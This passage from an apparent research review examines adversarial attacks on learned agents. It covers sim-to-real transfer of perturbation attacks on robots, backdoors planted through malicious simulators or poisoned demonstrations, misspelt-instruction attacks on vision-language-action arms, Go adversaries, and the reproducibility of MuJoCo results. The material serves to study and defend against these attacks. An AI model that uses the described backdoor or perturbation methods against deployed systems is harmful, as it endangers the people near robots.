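This is strong evidence of transfer because the attack also failed where it should have, at 2 degrees. If the real robot had been generally less stable than the simulated one, it might have fallen there too. The comparison covers only two error limits on flat ground, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed under other conditions.

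An attacker would need access to the robot's internal estimates and its commands to do this deliberately. But Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure is "non-negligible" even in normal operation. They measured the real robot's orientation errors with a motion-capture system and found peaks of almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because errors of the right size would also have to come in a damaging order and coincide with damaging commands. In simulation, neither the orientation errors nor the commands alone could topple the robot within the same limits. Shi and colleagues' other experiments suggest that such sequences rarely occur by chance. They tested a simpler walking policy with four standard kinds of push, using forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned attacker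 with the same force limit toppled the robot every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded. The 3-degree failure is therefore better evidence of the worst case than of what an owner should expect.

The physical test was narrower than the simulated ones. Shi and colleagues left out pushes because they couldn't reproduce them accurately, and they kept the robot on flat ground for safety. In simulation, an attacker that could observe the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then made it fall, but nobody has confirmed that behaviour on the real robot.

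A defence learned in simulation also worked on the real robot. Shi and colleagues retrained the walking policy with a 5 percent chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. New attackers then failed to topple it with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in the simulator and on the robot, where an operator also pushed it. A better search might still find an attack that works.

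*Not an Accident* (2026) makes a similar comparison for humanoid robots. It attacks safety filters, which adjust a robot's movements to prevent collisions. In one attack, the attacker adds a goal to the sequence the robot has to reach. The added goal brings the arm close to an obstacle, and the arm hits the obstacle when the robot moves on to its original goal. The researchers reproduced selected simulated scenarios on a real humanoid, with the same goals and obstacle positions. Every safety filter they tested failed in the same way as in simulation.

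This shows that the failures aren't products of the simulator, but it doesn't measure how often they transfer. The researchers chose scenarios they could reproduce faithfully, which are the ones most likely to transfer. They had good reason to be selective, since each test was meant to make a robot collide or stop suddenly, and they estimated the possible damage at $50,000.

### Robot arms with cameras

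The pasted patches in the LIBERO tests kept their shape no matter how the arm moved. In a real wrist camera's image, a flat patch on the table shrinks and distorts as the arm moves, and nearly disappears from a low angle.

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the attack on a solid object. The victim was a robot with a wrist camera that had learned in simulation to reach for a can of tomato soup. The attacker placed a mustard bottle in the scene and changed the pattern on its surface so that the robot would reach for the bottle instead.

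To find the pattern, they let the robot move for ten steps at a time, calculated how to change the pattern to draw the gripper towards the bottle, and repeated this 10,000 times. They started with distant views, in which only large shapes are visible, and gradually moved to close ones, in which fine detail matters. The attack also rewarded patterns that shifted the policy's attention from the can to the bottle. Drawing the robot towards the bottle also keeps the pattern in view, whereas making the arm swing away would soon take the pattern out of view.

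Lee and colleagues then tried the attack on a real robot. The bottle still misled the robot, but the effect was slightly weaker, which they attribute to lighting, shadows and printing. This test is more relevant to a physical attacker than one with a pasted patch, although the attacker still needed the victim's network to compute the pattern.

Attacks labelled "physical" in a table of results may have been tested only in simulation. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports attacks in a "simulated" and a "physical" setting, but it evaluates both in the LIBERO simulator. The labels refer to the model used to make the patch, which was trained on LIBERO tasks in the simulated setting and on recordings of real robots in the physical setting. The researchers then used the patch against other models, all trained on LIBERO, and the table shows how often those models completed their tasks.

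| Victim | No attack | Patch from a LIBERO-trained model | Patch from a model trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One OpenVLA-OFT model for all four suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| Four OpenVLA-OFT models, one per suite | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |

A patch works less well when the attacker's model was trained on different images than the victim, and a real attacker may not have the victim's training data. But the last column measures how well a patch transfers between models in one simulator, so it doesn't show whether a printed patch on a table would work.

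Other studies did use real arms, but developed the attacks on those arms rather than in simulation. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used misspelt instructions to redirect nine models in simulation, succeeding in 83 to 98 percent of eligible episodes. They also tested three kinds of model on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm. They trained each model on 50 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then searched for harmful instructions on the physical arm. Success at the original tasks collapsed under the edited instructions.

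On the real arm, Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran 15 trials per condition and moved objects by up to about 3 centimetres and 15 degrees between trials. This addresses a weakness of the simulated test, which used exactly the same starting position for the search and the final evaluation. An edited instruction can therefore still work after small changes in the scene, at least if the attacker has been able to practise on the same robot. The trials don't show that a misspelling found in LIBERO would work on a real arm.

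*ANNIE* (2025) tests an attack on a policy trained on real-world data to cut an apple. *ANNIE* applies the attack to recorded images and movements, then replays the resulting movements on the robot. In 4 of 10 trials, the robot pointed its knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. This shows that the arm can make the dangerous movement, but not whether the robot would have corrected itself, because the policy couldn't respond to new camera images during the replay.

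### Backdoors on real robots

A backdoor transfers from simulation to the real world more easily than a perturbation because it is part of the policy. When the victim's owner trains the policy in simulation and then installs it on a robot, the backdoor is installed too, and the attacker only has to produce the trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues tested whether Daze, the attack in which a malicious simulator makes an agent act at random if it ignores the trigger, works outside simulation. They trained one policy for a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, and another for a Fetch, a larger robot with an arm, both using images from depth cameras. When they moved the policies to the real robots, the triggers caused the planted behaviour there too. They believe this was the first demonstration of a reinforcement-learning backdoor on real robots.

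The conditions favoured transfer, since the simulated environments were designed to be almost identical to the real ones. The physical results are presented as demonstrations, with pictures, videos and recorded speeds, so they show that such a backdoor can still work outside simulation but not how often it does.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) gives rates for a real arm, though its backdoor came from poisoned demonstrations. The researchers adapted π0.5 to four tabletop tasks, using 200 ordinary demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones for each. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. When it was present, the robot was supposed to put the cup on a white plate and ignore its instructions. They ran 80 trials with the trigger and 80 without:

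| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger: robot completes its instructed task | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| Trigger: robot fails its instructed task | 72 of 80 | 90% |
| Trigger: robot completes the attacker's task | 46 of 80 | 57.5% |

The 90 percent figure overstates the attack's effect, because the robot failed 40 percent of its tasks without any trigger. The difference of 50 percentage points is a better estimate of the disruption, though some of that could come from having another object on the table. The last row is more convincing, because even a robot that often drops apples would rarely pick up an unrelated cup and set it on a particular plate by accident.

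The last row also shows why simulated success rates can be hard to match outside simulation. The robot completed its ordinary tasks 60 percent of the time and the attacker's task almost as often, so many of the attack's failures may come from the arm's general difficulty handling objects. The same backdoor could look far more reliable in a simulator where the same model completes nearly every ordinary task.

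### Does the car make a mistake?

Driving is the clearest example of why a misread image may not matter. A car approaches a stop sign over many frames and only needs to recognise it in time to brake. An attack that hides the sign in 90 percent of frames could have no effect on whether the car stops.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, judged stop-sign attacks by whether the car broke a traffic rule. The earlier attacks they tested had fooled the image-recognition part of the system, but none made the car break a rule. The attacks' designers had not accounted for how large the sign looks at each distance or for how a car moves and brakes. When Wang, Luo and colleagues designed a new attack that accounted for both, the rate of violations rose by about 70 percent.

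*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that published attacks could fool certain functions of the systems in commercial cars every time, but did much worse overall than earlier academic results implied. Many of these systems have the further protection of remembering a sign after detecting it, so hiding the sign a moment later has no effect.

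A test can measure the final outcome without being physical. Pan and colleagues attacked an agent in TORCS, a driving simulator, and measured the reward it collected over 500 frames. It normally earned 571 points. They computed one perturbation from the first ten frames and added it to all the later ones, which cut the total to about 9. With random noise of the same size, the agent earned 582. The agent had hundreds of chances to recover and didn't, so the attack did more than cause a few misreadings. But the attacker had to change the camera image directly.

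### Go has almost no gap

Go played on a computer is the real game, so the simulation doesn't have to model printers, cameras or friction. An attack that works in training should therefore work in any match against the same program.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversaries play Go badly by ordinary standards, but they won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The most effective one leads KataGo to connect its stones in a large ring, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save.

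People can carry out this attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the pattern and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Training the adversary required many queries to KataGo's network, but a person who knows the pattern only needs to be able to play against KataGo. People could carry out few of the attacks found in robot simulations, because no one can compute a new pixel pattern or joint error many times a second.

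An attack's success can still depend on the computer's version of the rules. An earlier attack by the same team got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. The attack won under a scoring system designed for computers, but human players would normally have scored those games as wins for KataGo. The ring attack doesn't rely on this difference in scoring.

Later defences have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three: training on hand-made positions that contain the pattern, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring attack. The weakness persists, and an unrealistic simulator cannot explain it.

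### When the simulator hides a weakness

A simulator can also make an agent look safer than it is, because it reveals only weaknesses that depend on things it includes. If Shi and colleagues had given their simulated robot a perfect orientation sensor, as many standard MuJoCo tasks do, they could not have found the failure at 3 degrees, but the real robot would still have had it.

The same problem affects agents that operate software by looking at screenshots and clicking. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, whose appearance and content researchers can change. Seven agents attempted 15 easy tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 trials across eight variations of the apps. One agent, Kimi-VL-3B, had an average success rate that ranged from 63 percent to 4 percent depending on the version.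 It did worst when the apps were in German or contained adversarial text, while another agent, UI-TARS, had trouble with a dark theme. For several agents, results varied more than twice as much across versions as within one. An attack tested on a single version could therefore look very effective or harmless depending on the colours and text the researcher chose.

Unrealistic environments seem to be common in at least one applied field. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that use deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity tasks, such as detecting intrusions, testing websites and defending networks. They judged that 12 papers used oversimplified environments, 15 made some effort at realism and 39 used environments that were realistic enough. Two reviewers assessed each paper and chose the milder judgement when the evidence was ambiguous, so the last group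 may be too large. They also found that 59 percent of the papers left part of the environment's definition unclear, which makes its realism hard for others to check.

These figures describe learned security agents in general. McFadden and colleagues excluded research on the security of the agents themselves unless it used reinforcement learning for a cybersecurity task, so we can't infer from the figures what share of adversarial-attack studies use realistic environments. The figures do show that studies of real-world problems don't always use realistic tests. Many of these papers deal with networks, malware and websites, where the real system is itself software and should be easier to copy faithfully than a robot.

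### What realism costs

More realistic environments are usually slower, so researchers can run fewer trials in them and measure an attack's success rate less precisely. With 4 successes in 10 trials, as in the knife experiment, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Lee and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes for each setting, at which an observed rate of 40 percent would be accurate to within about 4 points either way.

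Physical tests also give researchers less control. In a simulator, they can restart a run from the same state and change only the attack. On the SO-100 arm, people had to put every object back by hand and judge from video whether each task had succeeded. If a printed patch fails on such a robot, the researcher may not know whether the victim was robust to it, the printer changed its colours or someone mounted it slightly crooked.

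Even digital environments involve this trade-off. Ullrich and colleagues note that a full copy of a website can need more than 100 gigabytes of memory, whereas a copy of OpenApps needs less than 10 megabytes and starts every run from an identical state. The full copy looks more like the site an agent will use, but the small one let them discover how much success depends on the version, which they could hardly have done with a few large copies.

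More realism is therefore worth the effort when it concerns something the attack depends on. Simulating a patch seen by a wrist camera requires accurate perspective and lighting, while the exact friction of the table matters much less. For a robot that falls because it misjudges its own tilt, the simulator needs sensor errors of the right size, and photographic scenery would add nothing.

Shi and colleagues' approach keeps most of the advantages of both settings. They measured the real robot's errors, used them to limit the attack, and searched in a fast simulator. They then ran a few informative tests on the robot, including one that the simulator predicted it would survive. Also testing the robot with random disturbances of the same size would make the approach stronger, because researchers could then compare their effects with those of the attack.

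## Can published attack results be reproduced?

When a second team repeats an attack on a simulated agent, the weakness usually reappears, but its measured size can change by up to 50 percentage points. Some of the difference comes from chance in training, and some from changes to the simulator that aren't reflected in the environment's name. The MuJoCo wrestling and football contests are a good test case because the original victim agents are public, so anyone can attack them again.

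### The same victims, a new attack

The Safe RL Team's web article *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes one such attempt. The team rebuilt the attack of Gleave and colleagues in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and trained new adversaries against the released victims. They copied the original training settings and rewarded the adversaries only at the end of each game. This is part rerun and part replication, since the victims were the same but the code and the adversaries were new.

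| Victim | Adversary's wins, original | Adversary's wins, new code |
|---|---|---|
| Runner in You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 71% |
| First humanoid wrestler | 88% | 70% |
| Second humanoid wrestler | 62% | 12% |
| Third humanoid wrestler | 45% | 36% |

The new adversaries also won 81 percent of games in Kick and Defend and failed against all four ants, which the original adversaries had rarely beaten either. The broad pattern therefore held, but the second wrestler appears easy to beat in one study and the most robust of the three in the other.

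Luck in individual games can't explain these gaps. If each team played 1,000 games of You Shall Not Pass, a 15-point difference would be about eight times its standard error. Even if the Safe RL Team played only 100 games, the difference would be about three times its standard error.

How the adversary was chosen probably matters more. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and kept the best, while the Safe RL Team report one per victim and don't mention choosing it from several. If the adversaries' win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five will be about 12 points above the average. That would explain most of the gap in You Shall Not Pass, but not a fall from 62 to 12 percent.

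### Which outcome do the tables count?

The Safe RL Team published a table of percentages for each contest without saying whose wins they are. These are the figures for the first victim in each:

| Contest | Against its own adversary | Against an ordinary opponent | Against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 30.1 | 48.9 | 98.4 |
| Kick and Defend | 38.4 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| Sumo Ants | 60.2 | 39.4 | 66.0 |
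| Sumo Humans | 37.4 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

An opponent that moves at random couldn't win 98 percent of games against the runner, so the first row must count the victim's wins. The Kick and Defend figures also make sense if they count the victim's wins, but then the reported 81 percent fits only the third kicker, since adversaries won about 62 and 67 percent of games against the other two.

The ant figures also make sense as victims' win rates. They resemble those of Bui and colleagues, whose ant won 44 percent of games against an ordinary opponent and 59 percent against the original attack. They show that the new attack failed. The four ants won 60 to 69 percent of games against their adversaries, about the same as the 60 to 71 percent they won against an opponent that did nothing. The Safe RL Team attribute the failure to the ants' smaller observations, as Gleave and colleagues did, but repeating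 the same contest can't separate that cause from other possible ones.

The table's figures for Sumo Humans don't make sense as either the victims' or the adversaries' win rates. If they are the victims', the first wrestler won 37 percent of games against an adversary that supposedly won 70 percent, and the two add up to more than 100 percent. If they are the adversaries', the table should show 70, 12 and 36 percent for the three wrestlers, but it shows 37, 60 and 29.

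If the table counts victims' wins, its last column shows that the three wrestlers beat a randomly moving humanoid in only 7 to 11 percent of games. The original sumo rule could explain this, because it counts an untouched fall as a draw and a humanoid that moves at random soon falls over. If the Safe RL Team kept that rule instead of adopting Gleave and colleagues' version, their adversary would only have drawn when a victim fell untouched, so its win rate would be lower even if the victim fell just as often. This might explain much of the drop to 12 percent, but the team doesn't specify in its article which rule it used.

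### What does a masked opponent look like?

The Safe RL Team also repeated the test in which the victim can't observe its opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, the results agree closely. The original masked runner won 99 percent of games against the adversary and 22 percent against an ordinary opponent. The new one also won 99 percent against the adversary, and against an ordinary opponent it won 19 percent according to the team's text or 25 percent according to their table. The main evidence that this adversary wins through what the runner observes therefore held with different code and a new adversary.

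Masking failed in the other contests. The table shows how often each victim beat the adversary trained against it. It leaves out the Sumo Humans figures because it is unclear what they count.

| Contest | Normal victims' wins | Masked victims' wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 30% | 99% |
| Kick and Defend | 38%, 33%, 18% | 38%, 2%, 0.4% |
| Sumo Ants | 60%, 62%, 66%, 69% | 33%, 27%, 30%, 28% |

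The paper reports that masked victims won less than 4 percent of games against every opponent, but its own table contains figures as high as 58.8 percent. The victims' failure is real but less complete than the paper describes.

The Safe RL Team thinks the cause is a detail of the masking. In these other contests, the victim observes its opponent's position relative to its own. Suppose the opponent starts 4 metres ahead and the victim walks 3 metres towards it. The victim's reading should fall from 4 to 1 if the mask fixes the opponent's place in the arena, but it stays at 4 if the mask fixes the reading itself, as if the opponent had backed away at the victim's speed. The Safe RL Team fixed the reading. It believes that Gleave and colleagues updated the reading as the victim moved, but it rejected that approach as implausible when the environment is a black box.

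Gleave and colleagues write that they set the adversary's position to "a static value", which could mean either. Checking their public code could settle which they meant. Updating the reading is the better way to test how the attack works, whether or not a defender could do the same in practice, because it hides the opponent without showing the victim something that never happens in normal play. The Safe RL Team's failure is therefore weak evidence against the original result.

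Another possible explanation is that a frozen opponent may confuse networks with memory more than those without it. The runner in You Shall Not Pass chooses its action from the current observation alone, while all the other victims have networks that remember earlier steps. Running both kinds of mask on the same victims would show how much of the failure comes from the frozen reading.

### The same algorithm in different code

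The project that alternately trained the runner and its opponents had trouble reproducing the attack itself. Its author first used RLlib, a library for training many agents at once. RLlib's version of PPO, the algorithm Gleave and colleagues had used, didn't perform well enough to match their results. Two other libraries did no better. The author went back to Stable Baselines, the library from the original study, for the training and kept RLlib only to collect the games, with a network connection between the two.

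The name of an algorithm doesn't fully specify an attack, because two programs can both implement PPO and still differ in how they rescale observations or set a network's starting weights. Gleave and colleagues list twelve training settings and took the rest from their library's defaults, so someone who uses another library inherits different ones. Testing only with RLlib would have made the runner look harder to beat than it is.

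Moving a victim from one library to another can also introduce errors. The project's author rebuilt the runner's network in new code, copied the weights, and checked that both versions gave the same outputs for random inputs. This check takes little work and rules out a faulty copy as the reason an attack succeeds or fails.

### The same attacks on new victims

Attacks on sensor readings allow a stricter comparison, because different teams have run the same attacks on victim agents they obtained separately. Li and colleagues trained new agents and attacked them with OPTIMAL and PA-AD, which Sun, Zheng and colleagues had also tested. The perturbation limits were the same. The table gives the returns of agents with standard training.

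| Task | Study | No attack | Random noise | OPTIMAL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Sun, Zheng | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper | Li | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 823 |
| HalfCheetah | Sun, Zheng | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | Li | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | Sun, Zheng | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | Li | 5,381 | 5,329 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Both studies support the claim that these agents fail under small, well-chosen errors, since each attack does far more damage than noise on every task. On Hopper, however, PA-AD does more damage in one study and OPTIMAL does more in the other, although the two victims score almost the same without an attack. Noise lowers the Hopper score by 158 points in one study and 1,066 in the other. A ranking of attacks based on one victim per task may therefore reverse with a different victim.

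### What the ant can feel

Even a reader who knows the environment's name may not know what the victim observed. MuJoCo's ant can receive 27 numbers for its joint positions and velocities, and also the contact forces on each part of its body, which added another 84 numbers in versions 2 and 3 of the environment.

Users then discovered that all 84 contact-force values were zero with newer versions of the simulator. In the bug report *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) ran the ant for 10 million steps with random actions and saw only zeros. With an older version, 54 of the 84 values varied. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page confirms that users had reported the problem and lists the later changes. EnvPool, another library, offers the same tasks under the same names but with different observations.

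| Environment | Observed numbers | Contact forces |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, versions 2 and 3, older simulator | 111 | 84, of which 54 vary |
| Ant, versions 2 and 3, newer simulator | 111 | 84, all zero |
| Ant, version 4 | 27 | none by default |
| Ant, version 5, Gymnasium | 105 | 78 |
| Ant, version 5, EnvPool | 27 | none |

Sun, Zheng and colleagues' ant had 111 numbers, but this count alone doesn't tell readers whether it could feel the ground.

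The humanoid had the same fault in version 3 and earlier. According to the Farama Foundation, version 4 also had a bug that removed the penalty for hard contact with the ground. Release 0.21 of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, changed the humanoid's body in versions 2 and 3 without changing the version numbers. "Humanoid-v3" therefore refers to two slightly different robots, and the Farama Foundation warns that their training results aren't comparable.

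Other faults lasted until version 5. The Farama Foundation reports that Walker2d's right foot had a friction of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9. Some robots also kept earning the reward for staying upright when they were no longer upright. An attack that makes a robot fall could lower its score less under the old rule than under the new one, even if the robot behaves identically.

### Attacking inputs that never change

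The missing forces matter most when an attacker may change every number in the observation. Training adjusts each weight in a network's first layer in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always zero normally keeps its random starting value. This untrained weight has no effect in ordinary use, but an attacker who changes the input from 0 to $\epsilon$ lets it affect the network's output.

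The linear argument gives a rough idea of the effect. An attacker can shift a weighted sum by $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights it can reach. If the 84 untrained weights are about as large as the 27 trained ones, an attacker who uses all of them can shift the sum by

$$\frac{111}{27} \approx 4.1$$

times as much as one who changes only the working inputs. Random noise gains less from the extra inputs, because most of its changes cancel out. Its typical shift grows by $\sqrt{111/27}$, or about 2. The dead inputs therefore make an attack look stronger both in absolute terms and relative to noise, even though the ant learns nothing from them.

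Rescaling can make this much worse. Many training programs divide each observed number by its standard deviation, which for a dead input is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds a small constant to the variance, typically $10^{-8}$. If the attacker makes its change before this step, an error of 0.15 becomes

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{10^{-8}}} = 1{,}500$$

unless the program caps the result. If the attacker makes the change afterwards, it stays at 0.15. Two studies could both report a limit of 0.15 and test very different attacks.

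This calculation covers one weighted sum, but a trained network combines many. A direct test would attack the same ant twice, once through all 111 inputs and once through only the 27 that vary. In versions where the forces work, falsifying them can mimic a sensor that wrongly reports a foot touching the ground, whereas falsifying an input that never varies doesn't correspond to any sensor fault.

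In the discussion of the first bug report on this fault, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, one user argued that results from different simulator versions can't be compared, but that comparisons between methods within one version remain valid. Another worried that a method could win under one version and lose under the other. Both points apply to attacks. A fair comparison of two attacks on the faulty ant may not hold for an ant with working sensors, especially if one attack relies more on the contact-force inputs that are always zero.

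### More games or more victims?

Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pairing, which makes the individual win rates very precise. For a win rate of 86 percent, the 95 percent interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{1000}} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2 points either way. This describes how often one adversary beats one runner. It says nothing about how well the attack would work on another runner that someone trained in the same way.

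The three humanoid wrestlers indicate how large that second uncertainty is. The original win rates against them average 65 percent, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If $V$ is the number of victims, $m$ the number of games against each, $p$ the average win rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between victims, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/m}{V}}$$

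Playing more games reduces only the second term in the numerator. With 1,000 games per victim, that term is already about 200 times smaller than the first. The table shows the uncertainty for several designs, assuming that other victims vary as much as these three.

| Victims | Games against each | Total games | 95% margin on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | ±54 points |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | ±54 points |
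| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | ±16 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | ±8 points |

With three victims, the margin of error is so wide that we can infer very little about wrestlers in general from the average. Playing a hundred times as many games with the same three victims wouldn't change this. Spreading the original 3,000 games over 30 victims would reduce the margin to about a seventh of its size.

Luck in the attack also contributes to the spread between these victims, since each wrestler faced a different adversary. To separate this luck from differences between the victims, a researcher would need to train several adversaries independently against each of several victims and publish all the results, not only the best. Gleave and colleagues did part of this by plotting the lowest, median and highest win rates of their five adversaries during training.

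Studies have few victim agents because they take so long to train. In the alternating-training project, the simulation ran at about 1,000 steps per second on one processor. At that speed, the physics alone would take 8 to 16 days for a single wrestler's training. Simple robots such as Blockland's train far faster, so a researcher who wants to know how often training produces a vulnerable agent may learn more from 30 simple robots than from three complex ones.

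### Why report the median agent?

Some researchers do train many agents. Li and colleagues, for example, trained 17 with each method and reported the median because results varied so much between runs.

The agent with the median score is a reasonable choice of victim. A few agents that never learned to walk can pull down the average score and make it misleading. Reporting the best agent would make a training method look more reliable than it is, and comparing one team's best agent with another team's typical one would be unfair.

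Using the attacker's best run out of several is usually right, because the aim is to find out how badly the victim can fail. Gleave and colleagues were therefore right to keep the best of five adversaries, but their result depends on how many they tried. A team that trains only one should expect a lower figure.

However, the median of 17 agents is the ninth best, so eight agents could collapse under an attack while the median still looked robust. An engineer who trains and installs one robot could easily get one of those eight. Li and colleagues' standard deviations don't measure the differences between agents, because each comes from 50 episodes with the same agent. Without an attack, their median Walker2d agent scored 4,662 with a standard deviation of only 22, so that agent walks consistently, but the other 16 may not.

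The full list of 17 results would be more useful. Even the fifth and thirteenth results in ranked order would help, because in a random sample of 17 the true median falls between them about 95 percent of the time.

### What shared test suites fix

Two recent test suites are designed to make robustness results comparable. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six MuJoCo tasks with standard ranges for the robot's masses and the friction of the ground. A built-in function divides these ranges into an evenly spaced grid and tests the agent at every point, so teams that use the default settings test their agents in the same set of environments. The suite also includes pushes on the robot's body and an adversary that alters its actions.

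The standard grid prevents researchers from choosing convenient test conditions. However, the paper's table lists a normal mass of 3.53 for Hopper's torso and a test range of 0.1 to 3.0. If the table is correct, tests that vary the torso mass never include its normal value.

A shared grid doesn't reduce the variation between agents. Zouitine and colleagues trained ten agents per method and found that the spread was often too large for firm conclusions. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, they set the score of ordinary training to 0 and that of a robust method, M2TD3, to 1, and reported spreads of 2.27 and 3.32. If these are standard deviations across the ten agents, the difference of 1 has a standard error of about 1.3, so the results don't show which method is better. They would need about 65 agents per method for the difference to be twice its standard error.

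The suite varies the robot and the forces on it, but not what the robot observes, so it can't test attacks on sensor readings. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment itself, either at random or under an attacker's control. Users choose how often the disturbance occurs and whether it is present during training or only during testing. One task adds a second robot arm that gets in the first one's way, which comes close to an adversarial policy.

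The many options that make it easier to build a test also make it harder to know which test someone ran. Gu and colleagues used version 4 of Gymnasium's Ant environment in one experiment and version 5 in another. With default settings, the agent observes 27 numbers in version 4 and 105 in version 5.

The most unusual attacker is a large language model. It receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the victim. On the ant, it did more damage than random noise between 0.2 and 0.8. That noise is always positive, so it shifts every reading in the same direction. Noise centred on zero would be a useful second baseline. This kind of attack is also hard to rerun, because another team needs the same language model, prompt and sampling settings, and a company may change or withdraw the model. Saving every false state would at least let others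 check what the victim received.

Both suites are mainly for comparing training methods, so users train their own agents. A shared collection of trained victims would be at least as useful for attacks. With the wrestling players, for example, three teams could attack the same runner years apart. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both suites as young and not yet widely adopted, which means few results can be compared through them so far.

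### What to publish

For a rerun, another team must be able to recreate the same games or episodes. They need:

- the weights of the victim and the attacker, or the perturbations themselves if there is no trained attacker
- the code, with the exact versions of the environment, its library and the physics simulator
- a list of what the victim observes, including any inputs that never change
- the perturbation limit, and whether the attacker acts before or after the program rescales the observation
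- the rules for wins, draws and early endings, and any cap on rewards
- the random seeds and complete starting states, since a saved state can leave out something important, as LIBERO's did with the gripper's current command
- the number of wins, losses and draws for each pairing, or the return of each episode, with labels

Replicating a result requires less of the original material but a fuller account of the choices behind it. The second team will train its own victims, so it needs to know the training algorithm, its code, the number of steps and every setting, including the defaults. It also needs to know how many victims and attackers the first team trained, how that team chose which ones to report, and how the others performed. Without this information, a lower success rate could mean that the original result was a fluke or that the second team tried fewer attacks.

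The first team should also state which result they expect to hold for new victims. For the wrestlers, they could claim that adversaries beat most wrestlers trained this way more often than ordinary opponents do. A replication with new victims can test that claim, but not the claim that "an adversary wins 88 percent of games", which is about one network.

An exact rerun of an experiment can repeat its mistakes. Anyone who reran an experiment on the faulty ant with the same simulator would have got the same 84 zeros and the same success rate. A replication in a different version of the environment would have been more likely to expose the problem.
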